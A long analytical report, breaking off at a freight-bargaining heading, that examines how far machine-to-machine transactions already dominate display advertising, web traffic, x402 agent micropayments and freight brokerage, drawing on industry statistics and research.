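Machine-to-machine deals have almost certainly made up most display advertising transactions for more than a decade. An advertiser who buys ten million guaranteed views from a publisher makes one deal, while buying the same views at auction takes ten million deals. Auctions could therefore have made up nearly all transactions even in 2013, when they accounted for 19% of US spending.

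Wang and colleagues cite one demand-side platform that claimed to process 32 billion ad views a day by the mid-2010s, while the New York Stock Exchange traded about 12 billion shares a day. They conclude that advertising had overtaken finance in number of transactions. The comparison is loose, since one trade can cover hundreds of shares and a bidding platform may process many views that it never buys.

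Whether machines decide most US display ad spending depends on how social networks sell their ads. If all social ads are auctioned, they and real-time bidding together make up about 76% of programmatic spending. Programmatic spending is about 92% of display spending, so machines would decide roughly 70% of display spending. Some social ads sell at fixed prices, but the machine-decided share stays above half as long as auctions handle at least about 60% of social spending. Outside social networks, real-time bidding accounts for only about 42% of display spending. Preferred deals might bring the machine-decided share there up to half, because people fix the price but the buyer's software can still choose which ad views to buy. EMARKETER's published figures do not separate preferred deals from guaranteed deals.

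On the broad reading, machine-to-machine transactions therefore already dominate display advertising as a whole, overwhelmingly by number and very probably by value. Some of the ads are shown to bots, but this doesn't change who decides the sale.

A media buyer could object that people still make the decisions that matter. They choose the budget, goal and audience and negotiate the large contracts, so the auctions only spend money already committed. Aldridge's view that older trading algorithms merely executed human decisions would lead to the same conclusion here.

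The objection is right about contracts, so guaranteed deals should not count, but it is wrong about budgets. When the hotel chain sets aside $50,000 for a campaign, no publisher has agreed to sell it anything. The travel site might receive $4,000 or nothing, depending on the value two companies' programs assign to each reader. Those individual sales are the transactions, and they go through even when no one at the hotel chain is working. A budget limits the total the software can spend, much as a trading firm limits the losses its programs can run up.

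### AI agents that buy campaigns

Most of the software described so far is rule-based. Since late 2025, advertising companies have been testing AI agents on the work that comes before the auction, such as planning a campaign, finding publishers and agreeing terms. People still do most of the bargaining in this part of the market.

Such agents need a common format to deal with each other, and the industry has produced two. Six companies, including Yahoo and PubMatic, launched the Ad Context Protocol (AdCP) on 15 October 2025, with standard tasks for finding ad space and creating campaigns. IAB Tech Lab, the industry's technical standards body, named its own version Agentic Advertising Management Protocols (AAMP) on 26 February 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining agentic AI*). AAMP builds on the formats that existing auctions use, while AdCP describes what a buying system must do and is less tied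 to any particular system.

AAMP and AdCP do much the same job, overlapping on 13 functions according to IAB Tech Lab's COO (Rijo, 2026). The dispute over standards has slowed adoption, according to MediaPost's *What Happened To Agentic Media Buying?* (2026).

When market data was missing, earlier versions of the AAMP agents could invent a price per thousand views that looked just like a real one, a fault that ordinary bidding software does not have. Version 2.3, released in July 2026, records the source of each price in a negotiation, according to PPC Land. It also requires human approval for spending outside set value thresholds, according to The Desk (2026). Inside those thresholds, an agent can in principle commit money by itself, which would count as a machine decision.

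Few buyers have gone that far. The first published test was a campaign for the drinks company Geloso, which the agency Butler/Till ran between December 2025 and January 2026. PubMatic, whose system handled the purchase, calls it "fully autonomous". Digiday's *Butler/Till's first agentic media buying tests cut media and supply chain costs* reports that staff wrote the brief and an agent built on Anthropic's Claude passed the requirements to PubMatic's agents. One of those agents proposed ad space. After the agency's staff approved it, the Claude agent confirmed the order and PubMatic's existing software carried out the purchase. Because the order waited for staff approval, the deal was not machine-to-machine.

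In the test, intermediaries' costs fell by 82%, the price per thousand views fell by 30%, and the campaign delivered 40% more views. The last two results are nearly equivalent, since a fixed budget buys about 43% more views when the price drops by 30%. Much of the saving came from bypassing the demand-side platform and its fees. A person who knew the direct route could have done that too, though PubMatic argues that the agent made the route usable without such expertise.

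In a statement carried by Pipeline's *PubMatic AgenticOS Accelerates Globally*, PubMatic later announced 30 live agent-run campaigns in five countries, more than 1,000 "AI-enabled deals" and "millions of dollars" in total transactions. The number of deals is a poor measure of autonomy because PubMatic's AI tools include a chat assistant that helps people find ad space. Even if the transactions totaled $50 million, they would be less than 0.03% of the $180 billion that US advertisers spent on programmatic display in 2025. EMARKETER's *PubMatic and Optable turn agentic ad buying into live campaigns* reports that about half of roughly 30 campaigns connected PubMatic's buying agent to another company's agent, which packages publishers' audience data. AI agents are therefore known to have worked for both sides in only about 15 campaigns, some of which may have needed approval, as the Geloso campaign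 did.

Jochen Schlosser, technology chief of the ad-software company Adform, said that by September 2026 very little money was passing through either AdCP or AAMP (Rijo 2026, *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale*). Schlosser has some reason to play down the urgency, because Adform sells software to both buyers and sellers and would pay to support both protocols. But Schlosser's claim that people "don't crave for autonomy they crave for assistance" fits the products on sale. Rijo finds that nearly every advertising agent released so far either recommends an action or waits for approval. On the social network X, agents can create campaigns through the advertising API, but every campaign they create starts paused.

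## Automated traffic on the web

Bots, programs that carry out automated tasks online, now make more than half of all requests for web pages. This share does not measure purchases, and it varies with what the company measuring the traffic counts and how it recognises a bot.

### How a network recognises a bot

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that more than 20% of the web is behind it. Cloudflare rates each request from 1 (almost certainly a bot) to 99 (almost certainly a person), according to its customer guide *Bot scores*.

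1. Cloudflare compares the request with a database of known malicious fingerprints. A firm match gets a score of 1.
2. A machine-learning model estimates the probability that a person sent the request. It uses the request's headers (technical details that a browser sends along), the pattern of the visit and signals from the browser. Most scores above 1 come from this model.
3. A small script in the page can look for headless browsers, which software controls without a visible window.

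Cloudflare's public Radar statistics count requests with scores below 30 as bot traffic and all others as human, according to the company's *Bot classes*. The published share of bot traffic is therefore based on predictions, and nobody can check whether most of them are right.

Detection tools misclassify both bots and people. Imperva (2023), a security company, found that Google Analytics and similar tools had mistaken 53% of malicious bots for people in 2015. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, cites a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems mistook 7% to 15% of real traffic for bots. AI agents make detection harder because many work inside an ordinary browser. Lee and Elmore of Cloudflare describe in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* how a single visit can switch from human to agent and back, for example when a shopper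 browses a store and leaves the checkout to an assistant, so that neither label fits the whole visit.

### What the three main sources count

Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) puts the automated share of traffic to the sites Imperva protects at 51% in 2024 and 53% in 2025. Cloudflare's best-known figure covers only requests for web pages, of which 57.5% were automated in June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments* (2026). HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) covers more than one quadrillion interactions on its customers' sites. Its main results are that automated traffic grew 23.5% in 2025 and human traffic grew 3.1%, according to PPC Land (2026).

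Whether bots make most web requests can depend on which requests are counted. Weiss (2026) reports in *The Great Divergence* that bots made more than half of the page requests on Cloudflare's network in the first quarter of 2026, but only 30.5% of requests for all kinds of content. This is probably because a person's browser also loads the pictures, scripts and other files on a page, while many crawlers take only the text. For example, if bots request 57 pages and people request 43, bots make 57% of page requests. If the bots load nothing else but people's browsers load two more files per page, people make 129 requests in total, and the bots' share of all requests is about 31%.

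All three companies sell services that deal with bots. Imperva blocks them, HUMAN Security distinguishes them from people, and Cloudflare offers tools to block AI crawlers or charge them. Each company gains if website owners believe that bots are everywhere, which is a reason to distrust its choice of headline more than the underlying counts. A less obvious problem is that the companies' customers may be unrepresentative, since sites that pay for protection against bots probably attract more of them than the average site does. HUMAN Security has only around 1,200 customers, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026).

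The sources also disagree about how fast the automated share is growing. On Imperva's network, it rose from 51% to 53% in 2025. It would have reached 55.5% if traffic there had grown at HUMAN Security's rates.

### An earlier majority that disappeared

Imperva has two yearly series of reports on bot traffic because in 2019 it bought Distil Networks, which started the Bad Bot Report. Imperva's own early reports counted visits to sites that used its Incapsula service.

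| Year | Automated share of visits (Incapsula) | Automated share of traffic (Bad Bot Report) |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 51% | |
| 2013 | 61.5% | 43.0% |
| 2014 | 56% | probably above 50% |
| 2015 | 48.5% | 45.6% |
| 2017 | | about 42% |
| 2018 | | 37.9% |
| 2019 | | 37.2% |
| 2021 | | 42.3% |
| 2022 | | 47.4% |
| 2023 | | 49.6% |
| 2024 | | 51% |
| 2025 | | 53% |

The visit counts come from Imperva's *Bot traffic is up to 61.5% of all website traffic* (2013), *2014 Bot Traffic Report* (2014) and *2015 Bot Traffic Report* (2015). In the other column, the 2017 and 2018 figures come from The Next Web's *Bots drove nearly 40% of internet traffic last year* (2019), the 2019 figure from TechSpot's *Nearly half of all internet traffic in 2022 came from bots* (2023), and the 2023 figure from Thales' *Bots Now Make Up Nearly Half of All Internet Traffic Globally* (2024). The rest come from Imperva's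 2023 and 2026 reports. The 2014 entry is an inference based on harmless bots making up 36.3% of traffic that year and malicious bots making up 23.6% the year before.

Bots outnumbered people about a decade before the recent headlines, then lost their majority. Thales, the French group that now owns Imperva, called the 2023 bot share of 49.6% the highest Imperva had reported since 2013, but that is true only if one ignores the visit counts. The two series also differed by 18 points in 2013, so joining them into one line would be misleading.

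Imperva attributed most of the 2014 decline in the bots' share of traffic to RSS bots, which check websites for new articles. In 2015 the main cause was growth in human traffic. How often search crawlers return to a site depends little on its popularity, while people concentrate on popular sites. On sites with at least 100,000 daily visits, the bots' share fell from 54.3% to 39.7% in a year. Some of that drop may reflect a change in the sample, which grew from 20,000 sites to 35,000. The number of bot visits kept rising throughout, so bots lost share in the same way that trading programs did in Nasdaq futures in 2017.

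A second reversal of this kind looks less likely while human traffic grows by only 3% a year. But crawling can slow down. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the automated share of page requests in its data fell from about 57% in January 2025 to 53% on 2 December.

### What the bots are doing

Bots on the web do four main kinds of work:

- Crawlers copy pages in bulk, either to build a search index or to train AI models.
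- Scrapers fetch particular facts, such as a current price, often because somebody has asked a chatbot a question.
- Attack bots try out stolen passwords, test stolen card numbers or flood a site with requests.
- Agents acting for a user move through a site, fill in forms and sometimes reach the checkout.

Each company defines these groups differently, so their figures don't add up to a single total. For 2025, Thales (2026) classes 40% of all traffic as bad bots and 47% as human; the remaining 13% is harmless bots. The "bad" category includes fraud, but also shops that copy a competitor's prices without permission, so the 40% is not a measure of attacks. HUMAN Security reports that 3.37% of logins at its typical customer were attempts to take over somebody's account.

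Cloudflare attributed an average of 43.5% of page requests in 2025 to people, 47.9% to bots unrelated to AI, 4.5% to Google's main crawler and 4.2% to AI bots, according to PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic*. Cloudflare counts Google's crawler separately because it gathers pages for both search and AI training. Even if all of that crawler's requests counted as AI traffic, AI would account for less than a sixth of automated page requests.

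Most AI traffic is crawling for training data. In December 2025, HUMAN Security attributed 74% of AI-driven traffic to training crawlers, 24% to scrapers and 1.7% to agents. Akamai (2026), which runs another large network, also found that training crawlers were the largest group.

### How small the agents' share is

HUMAN Security's most quoted figure is that agent traffic grew 7,851% in a year, to about 80 times its earlier volume. Agents made up about 0.6% of AI-driven traffic over the whole of 2025, with crawlers and scrapers making up the rest. By December, agents had reached 1.7% of AI-driven traffic, not of all traffic.

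Cloudflare's figure of 4.2% of page requests gives a rough idea of how much traffic is AI-driven. Multiplying it by the December figure of 1.7% gives 0.07% of all page requests, or about one in 1,400. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the two companies have different customers and definitions. On Cloudflare's network in early 2026, agents made up 0.16% of traffic from verified bots, which are bots that identify themselves and pass a check.

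Both figures probably miss agents that pass for people. They also leave out a lot of work software does at a person's request. When a chatbot opens a page to answer a question, HUMAN Security counts it as a scraper. Cloudflare calls this "user action" crawling and found that it grew more than 15-fold in 2025. The person who asked usually still decides what to do with the answer.

If agents' traffic grew 80-fold again while all other traffic stayed constant, its share would rise from 0.07% to about 5%. HUMAN Security cautions that the first 80-fold rise started from a very low base. Part of that rise followed the launch of OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser in October 2025, and such a boost may not recur every year.

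### The missed crossover

In March 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, predicted that bots would overtake people online in 2027. TechCrunch's *Online bot traffic will exceed human traffic by 2027, Cloudflare CEO says* reported the forecast, which Osmonbekov dates more exactly to the end of that year. On 3 June 2026, Prince announced that it had already happened. "Thought it would be end of 2027, then early 2027," Prince wrote, as quoted in IBM's *The web’s top user?*

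Much of the forecast's miss seems to come from a change of measure. The starting points reported alongside the forecast were about 20% automated traffic before generative AI and 31% to 33% in early 2026, according to The Dallas Express' *Bots surpass human traffic online, Cloudflare CEO says* (2026). Those figures match Cloudflare's count of all content, but the chart behind the June announcement covers only web pages, as Affiverse points out. Bots already averaged more than 56% of web page traffic in 2025, so they had overtaken humans on that measure before June 2026. Humans still accounted for about two-thirds of all traffic after the announcement, according to flyingpenguin's blog post *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump*. The evidence does not show that Prince lied, since confusing the two charts would produce the same discrepancy. If his original forecast was about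 all traffic, it has not failed yet.

Prince's explanation that agents were growing faster than expected is also doubtful. Agents were a tiny part of the bot traffic that Cloudflare could identify, although some may have been among the bots that don't identify themselves. The bots' share also fluctuates from day to day. TechSpot's *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* (2026) gives it as 56%, with a high of 62% within the previous week.

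The episode gives little support for the view that experts underestimate automation, or for moving forecasts of machine purchases a year or so earlier. A few companies can raise web traffic by themselves, without any shopper's consent. OpenAI's bots alone produced about 69% of the AI-driven traffic that HUMAN Security observed. A purchase, however, needs a buyer who lets software spend money, a seller who accepts the order and some agreement about who pays when the software makes a mistake. Rudy Yang, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Osmonbekov that payments and liability remain unsolved for agents.

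Prince had access to some of the best traffic data in the world, yet announced the crossover less than three months after predicting it, and more than a year early by Prince's own reckoning. A forecast of machine purchases can go wrong in the same way if it doesn't specify whether it counts deals or money.

### From page requests to purchases

Traffic is a poor guide to sales. Prince told TechCrunch that someone shopping for a digital camera might visit five websites, while an agent doing the same job will often visit 1,000 times as many. If 1,000 shoppers each bought a camera and one of them used such an agent, the other 999 would make 4,995 visits and the agent would make 5,000. Software would account for about half of the traffic but at most 0.1% of the purchases, and for none if the agent only recommended a camera.

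In HUMAN Security's data for 2025, product and search pages made up 77% of agent activity, account pages 8.8%, login pages 5% and checkout pages 2.3%. In its coverage of the report, PPC Land treats agents that complete a checkout as making transactions without direct human involvement. But a person may have approved the basket first, which the page data wouldn't show. Checkout visits also don't always lead to a sale. HUMAN Security's researchers watched a fraudster use an AI browser agent to add cards 11 times and attempt payment six times, apparently to find a stolen card that worked.

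Traffic is still a useful early sign of where machines browse. Retail sites received 46.6% of agent traffic in 2025, streaming and media sites 28.5%, and travel sites 19.2%. If agents start to buy in large numbers, the purchases are likely to appear first in retail and travel. A rising share of agent traffic on checkout pages would be a better signal of this than a rise in total bot traffic, but only merchants' and payment companies' records could confirm the sales. A page request is itself a transaction only where the site charges for it, as Cloudflare's pay-to-crawl service allows.

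## Paid API calls and payments between machines

Few websites charge for page requests, but companies have long charged each other for data and services that one program requests from another through an application programming interface (API). A weather company might charge a cent per forecast, and AI companies charge for their models' answers.

Normally a person at the buying company opens an account, accepts the price list and gives the program a key that identifies the account. The program then makes as many calls as it needs, and the seller sends a monthly bill. This business is old and very large, and AI companies alone sell billions of dollars' worth of model access a year this way. But each metered call is made under the original deal, in which a person fixed the item, the seller and the price, and the software decides only how much to use. If every metered call counted as a new deal,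 machines would have dominated this market long before AI agents existed.

An agent makes a new machine-to-machine purchase when it finds a seller, accepts its price and pays for a single API call. Payment systems built for such purchases have existed only since 2025.

### One x402 payment, step by step

The most widely used of these systems is x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. Web servers answer requests with numbered codes, such as 404 for a missing page. In 1997 the web's engineers reserved code 402, "Payment Required", so that sites could charge for content, but as Visa explains, it went unused because card fees made small payments uneconomic.

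Suppose an agent is comparing hotels in Porto and needs the text of a web page. A scraping service sells it for one cent.

1. The agent's software requests the text from the seller's server.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price, the address to pay and the currencies it accepts.
3. The agent's wallet, a program that controls its digital money, signs an authorisation to transfer one cent. The agent repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
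4. The server passes the authorisation to a company called a facilitator. The facilitator checks it, submits the transfer to a blockchain (a shared public ledger) and pays the network's fee. It never holds the money itself, according to Cloudflare.
5. The server sends the text and a receipt.

The exchange takes two requests and two replies, and the buyer needs no account, key or contract, according to Polygon, which runs one of the blockchains that x402 uses. Nearly all payments are in USDC, a digital token designed to be worth one dollar.

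*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes how a developer gives an agent an allowance, which the agent spends without asking about each purchase. The buyer's decision is then made by a machine. Some wallets still require a person to approve each payment, according to CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*, and those purchases don't count as machine-to-machine transactions.

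Sellers nearly always just post a price, so these purchases count as machine-to-machine transactions only on the broad reading. Even when the seller is an AI company, its model produces the answer but doesn't decide whether to sell it.

### Why small payments need a different system

Card networks can't profitably handle one-cent purchases one at a time. *Who Pays the Agent?* (Harvey) puts the fixed fee on a card payment at about 30 cents, 30 times the price of the hotel page, and the cost of settling a payment in digital dollars at $0.0001. The second figure looks low, and Harvey wrote in conversation with Coinbase and the blockchain company Tempo, which both have an interest in such payments. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives two estimates of the network fees on 136.7 million x402 payments, $143,000 and $356,000, or about 0.1 and 0.26 cents per payment.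 Both are tiny compared with a card fee but at least a tenth of a one-cent purchase.

The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which Tempo and the payments company Stripe launched in March 2026, uses the same pattern of request, price and payment. The main difference is that buyers can also pay by card, for which Visa has written a specification. In its first few weeks, MPP handled about $25,000 in roughly 115,000 payments, an average of about 22 cents each. Public counts such as Dune's *Agentic Payments* omit MPP payments made without a blockchain.

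The card networks' own schemes for agents mostly provide a way to prove to a shop and a bank that an agent is allowed to spend a particular person's money. They suit larger purchases, such as a flight or a pair of shoes, where a 30-cent fee hardly matters.

### How many payments, and how large

Counts of x402 payments differ by date, blockchain and whether the analyst first removed suspicious activity. Most x402 payments run on Base, a blockchain developed by Coinbase, but some run on others, such as Solana and Polygon. *The 0.0001% Problem* (Vaughn, 2026) gives a total of 165 million transactions worth about $50 million. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, covers the longest period.

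| Source | Coverage | Payments | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaughn | To April 2026 | 165 million | $50 million | 30 cents |
| Visa | To April 2026, without suspicious activity | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |

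In the newest count for Base, the analytics company Chainalysis found just over 138 million payments by the third quarter of 2026, according to Grigera Naón. Ling and colleagues had already counted 136.7 million by 23 June. Unless the two methods differ a lot, activity fell sharply over the summer, when Base added only about 1.3 million payments, roughly as many as it had handled every nine days in the first half of the year.

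Some of the activity may have moved elsewhere. *AI Agents Made 8 Million Payments on the XRP Ledger* (Daodu, 2026) reports eight million x402 payments in one month on the XRP Ledger, a blockchain that none of the table's counts is known to include. Very little money seems to be involved. In July, *x402 Protocol Fuels 1.4M AI Agent Transactions on Ripple XRPL* (Francis, 2026) reported 1.43 million transactions there but only 4,463 XRP in payments to merchants, or about 0.003 XRP per transaction.

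Vaughn also writes that 95% of x402 transactions were priced at $1 or more, which can't be right. If 95% of the 165 million payments were for at least $1, they would add up to at least $157 million, three times the reported total. The figure probably comes from Chainalysis, which found that payments of $1 or more made up 95% of the *value*, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone*. More than 87% of payments on Base were for less than 10 cents, so at most 13% of payments there can have been for $1 or more.

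### How much of it is trade

Most x402 payments are not purchases from an independent seller. Ling and colleagues sorted every such payment on Base by what could be proven about it from the ledger. They traced where each paying wallet got its money and where the receiving wallet sent it next, and treated wallets with the same unusual source of funds as linked.

| Where the payment went | Share of payments | Share of value |
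|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or around a closed loop | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| To another wallet in the same linked group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| To a wallet outside the payer's group | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Payments around a closed loop are certainly not trade. Payments within a linked group probably aren't trade either, though some could be the internal bookkeeping of a company that holds wallets for real customers. Of the $12.8 million that went to outsiders, Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 to sellers in Coinbase's public catalogue. They therefore put genuine trade between $0.19 million and $20.3 million over 280 days.

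A few operators produced most of the payments. In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves 27 million times, then all stopped within two seconds of each other. Another operator put $40 or $50 into each of 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to a collecting wallet. That wallet returned 98% of the money to its source, so the operation cost only about $6,900.

Ling and colleagues point out that operators can benefit from inflating the count, though they make no claim about these operators' intentions. Public rankings order services by number of payments, and the promoters of some crypto tokens cite payment counts. Inflating the count also cost almost nothing while facilitators covered the network fees. When the largest facilitator began to charge for each payment on 1 January 2026, the number of daily payments fell by about 680,000, although some operators were winding down at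 about the same time.

Speculation caused the first surge in x402 payments in October 2025, when buyers of a joke cryptocurrency called PING had to make small payments through x402 to create new coins.

Hodge reached a similar conclusion by removing self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million of the $52.7 million. It is harder to tell how much of that came from AI agents, because an ordinary script leaves the same record. Hodge's loose test required payments that averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. The strict test also required months of activity and either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller. Payers that passed the loose test accounted for 7.5% of the $25.6 million, or about $1.9 million since May 2025. Those that passed the strict test accounted for 0.6%, or about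 $150,000.

Hodge concedes that these tests miss agents that keep buying from one service at a fixed price. That omission matters less here because, if a developer chose the service and wrote it into the program, the purchase resembles a metered contract, even though the agent pays for each call separately.

Fake activity has declined, but real activity has not obviously replaced it. The data company Artemis flagged an average of 64% of transactions as artificial between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon*. That share later fell to 20–30%, according to Four Pillars' *Where you at, x402?*, and the total number of payments also fell. *Is there an agentic payments bubble?* (Adams, 2026) reports that x402 volume dropped 93% during 2026.

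After removing suspicious activity, Visa and Artemis estimated cumulative spending at $15.0 million in April. The estimate was $19 million in August, according to The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M*, which means spending grew by about $1 million a month. About 4,000 wallets made 90% of all spending to date. CryptoSlate reported 2.89 million payments a month in the spring at 52 cents each, or $1.5 million a month.

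*Polygon Just Overtook Base in the Race for Real AI-Agent Payments*, by contrast, gives $32 million of real volume for part of July alone. That figure is hard to believe, because a month later Visa and Artemis counted $19 million for the protocol's entire history.

### What agents buy

Calls to AI models are the largest category of x402 purchases, followed by data and search, according to Chainalysis figures in FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026). An answer from a language model might cost two cents and a piece of code eight cents. Agents also rent computing power, pay for automated security checks on code, and buy images and browser sessions. Chainalysis's full count probably includes many of the payments that Ling and colleagues traced to linked wallets, and the ranking could change without them.

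Some sellers are resellers. StableEnrich, for example, combines business data from several providers and sells it for pennies per request, mostly to sales teams whose agents pay automatically, according to *AI agents are starting to buy things. But how much?*. Such resellers could increase the number of machine-to-machine purchases, as middlemen do in futures trading, if they also pay their own suppliers by the call.

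The marketplaces where agents look for such services have few active sellers. In June 2026 Coinbase's catalogue had 25,163 listings for services that take payment on Base, but these listings used only 811 distinct payment addresses. Two addresses accounted for 77% of the listings and had earned about $2,200 between them. Only 249 of the 811 addresses had ever earned $10 or more. When Ling and colleagues sent a test request to each of the 910 websites behind the listings, only about half returned a price.

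The customers of listed services seem real. They buy much more at some hours of the day than at others, as people do, while wallets in closed loops pay at nearly the same rate day and night. This suggests that the agents making real purchases are mostly working on tasks people give them during the day.

### Charging crawlers by the page

Charging for web pages could add far more purchases than model calls, because crawlers already request enormous numbers of pages. A crawler that paid a tenth of a cent per page would make ten million purchases for $10,000.

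So far, publishers and AI companies have mostly preferred contracts. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements since 2023 and describe licensing as still "largely bespoke". Like a guaranteed deal in advertising, each agreement is one human decision, however many pages the crawler then loads. Cloudflare sells a service for charging by the page, but its review of the year doesn't give the number of pages sold that way. In the review, Cloudflare says that buyers and sellers have trouble finding each other, that nobody has settled how to value content, and that discovery has to improve before pricing can.

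Payment per page is a poor fit for training crawlers, because a company that wants a newspaper's whole archive can negotiate for all of it at once. It works better for a chatbot that needs one current article from a site it may never visit again.

### Whether subscriptions stay cheaper

For APIs too, the 30-cent card fee is an obstacle only if the seller charges for each call separately. Suppose a sales team's agents make 10,000 one-cent calls a month. If the seller bills a card once, the fee is 30 cents plus perhaps 3% of the $100, or $3.30. Settling each call separately would cost $10 to $26 at the network fees Ling and colleagues estimated, but $1 at Harvey's figure of $0.0001 per call, so which method is cheaper depends on which figure is right. But sellers often give discounts to customers who commit to a large volume, and a finance department can plan for a fixed bill more easily than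 for an agent's spending.

Sellers that accept x402 for scraping, browser sessions and images also take cards. x402 is useful to them because it lets a developer or an agent try a tool once without a subscription. If the tool is worth using every day, the buyer has a reason to open an account, and purchases made through the account no longer count as x402 transactions. Payment per call would then remain a way to buy samples and rarely needed services.

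Eric Jardine, head of research at Chainalysis, expects growth to be exponential because each new seller makes the system more useful to buyers, and each new buyer makes it more useful to sellers. Chainalysis also reports that about 90% of the active wallets it tracked received more money within 30 days, up from 71% a year earlier, which Grigera Naón takes as a sign of ongoing work rather than experiments. This is weak evidence, because regular use is, if anything, more typical of the artificial traffic. The wallets that Ling and colleagues found in closed loops stayed active for a median of 220 days, compared with 16 days for customers of listed services.

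The stronger argument for payment per call is that agents may come to use many more services than people do, and use each only a few times. Opening an account with every service would take more effort than the calls are worth.

### Dominant by number, negligible by value

Agents could make most of the transactions in this market without taking much business from contracts, because a $100,000 contract and a one-cent call each count as one transaction.

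Machines may already make most of the deals in this market. On Base, 20.5 million payments went to wallets outside the payer's group in about nine months. That could well exceed the number of API contracts people signed in that time, but there is no published count of those contracts. Ling and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate that 88% of the payers behind those payments behaved like artificial ones. The model may overstate this share, since real agents also make small, regular payments.

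The number of payments is nearly useless for deciding when the market crosses the threshold, because one operator made 31.6 million of them for a small sum. Payments to unrelated, identifiable sellers are a better measure. *What is the latest verifiable floor for x402 settlement activity?* (2026), by the tracker x402intel, traced $32,900 on Base from 5,620 buyers to listed sellers in the 30 days to 12 October. That is a minimum, but even the $20.3 million upper limit for genuine trade is a tiny fraction of what companies spend on model access under ordinary contracts.

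## Freight booking

A company that sells API calls can post one price and serve any number of buyers. A trucking company has a limited number of trucks, and its price for a load depends on where each truck is and where it has to go next. People have therefore negotiated many freight prices one load at a time, by telephone and email. Language models can now do some of this negotiating.

### Two deals for one truckload

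Suppose a juice company in Atlanta (the shipper) needs to send a full truckload to Dallas on Tuesday.

1. The shipper's transportation management system (TMS), a program for planning shipments, offers the load to a trucking company (the carrier) that has a contract with the shipper. The contract fixes a price for the route but usually lets the carrier turn down individual loads. If the carrier refuses, the TMS tries the next one on its list.
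2. If they all refuse, the shipper asks freight brokers for a spot rate, which is a price for this load alone. One broker quotes $2,000, and the shipper accepts.
3. The broker now needs a truck for less than $2,000. It contacts carriers it knows and advertises the load on a load board, a website where carriers look for work.
4. A carrier's dispatcher, or a driver who owns a single truck, calls about the load. They bargain and settle on $1,750.
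5. The broker checks the carrier's registration and insurance and sends a rate confirmation, a short contract with the price and terms. The carrier signs it.

The broker keeps $250. It sells a service to the shipper and buys one from the carrier, and either deal can be machine-to-machine even if the other isn't.

| Deal | Buyer's side | Seller's side |
|---|---|---|
| Shipper and contract carrier | The TMS can send the offer | The carrier's system can accept by rule |
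| Shipper and broker (spot) | Usually a person picks a quote | Software can set the price and reply |
| Broker and carrier (spot) | Software advertises the load and sometimes bargains; staff often confirm | Usually a dispatcher or driver decides |

Many contract loads may already count as machine-to-machine deals on the broad reading. Large shippers send their offers by EDI, and a carrier's system can accept one automatically if a truck is free. People set the price months earlier, but software determines whether the carrier takes the load. There seems to be no public count of automatic acceptances. Some shippers can't take part because they have no TMS. Shchedrina reports in *Survey* that this was true of about 18% of shippers surveyed by the transport-software company Trimble.

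### What the largest broker has automated

C.H. Robinson, the largest US freight broker according to S&P Global (2025), has automated its price quotes to shippers. Its employees used to answer about 60% of requests and took up to 20 minutes. An AI agent now answers all of them in 31 seconds, according to Fortune's *AI is handling 100% of C.H. Robinson's customer quotes* (2026). These figures come from the company's chief executive, Dave Bozeman, who was speaking at a conference that C.H. Robinson supported as a partner.

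A quote becomes a sale only when the shipper accepts it. Software then processes the order in 90 seconds and can make pickup and delivery appointments at 42,000 locations, according to C.H. Robinson (2026). The order agent alone saves 600 hours of work a day, Bozeman says in McKinsey's *The Exchange*. Another agent collected 318,000 tracking updates from one type of phone call in September 2025. All of this work follows a sale, so it could be fully automated while people still made every deal.

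In the McKinsey interview, Bozeman also said that the company had automated more than three million shipping tasks. That is less impressive given that the company manages 37 million shipments a year, according to Bozeman (2026) in *AI is powerful. Human expertise makes it matter*, and each shipment involves several tasks. But the three million figure is probably out of date, because Bozeman counted a little over 30 AI agents at the time, and the company had hundreds by March 2026.

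C.H. Robinson compared truckload shipments between January 2024 and January 2026 and found that on-time pickup was 7% better on average when AI handled the orders and appointments. The AI may not have caused the difference, since the agents may have received simpler shipments.

The company says much less about how it hires trucks. In its March statement, it lists "securing capacity" among the steps that AI supports and says carriers book the loads AI recommends four times faster. The statement doesn't include the share of trucks that software hires without an employee's approval, which is the number needed to judge how automated the deals between broker and carrier are.

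Bozeman writes that staff still deal with closed ports, sudden changes in demand and customer relationships, and that no shipment is generic enough to leave to an agent. A broker has good reason to tell its customers this. But Bozeman also told McKinsey that productivity had risen by more than 40% since the end of 2022. If productivity means shipments per employee, each shipment now takes almost 30% less labour.

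Shippers can buy agents too. In September, Loadsmart (2026) announced a set of agents that work inside large shippers' own systems, supported by human freight operators.

### Bargaining by telephone

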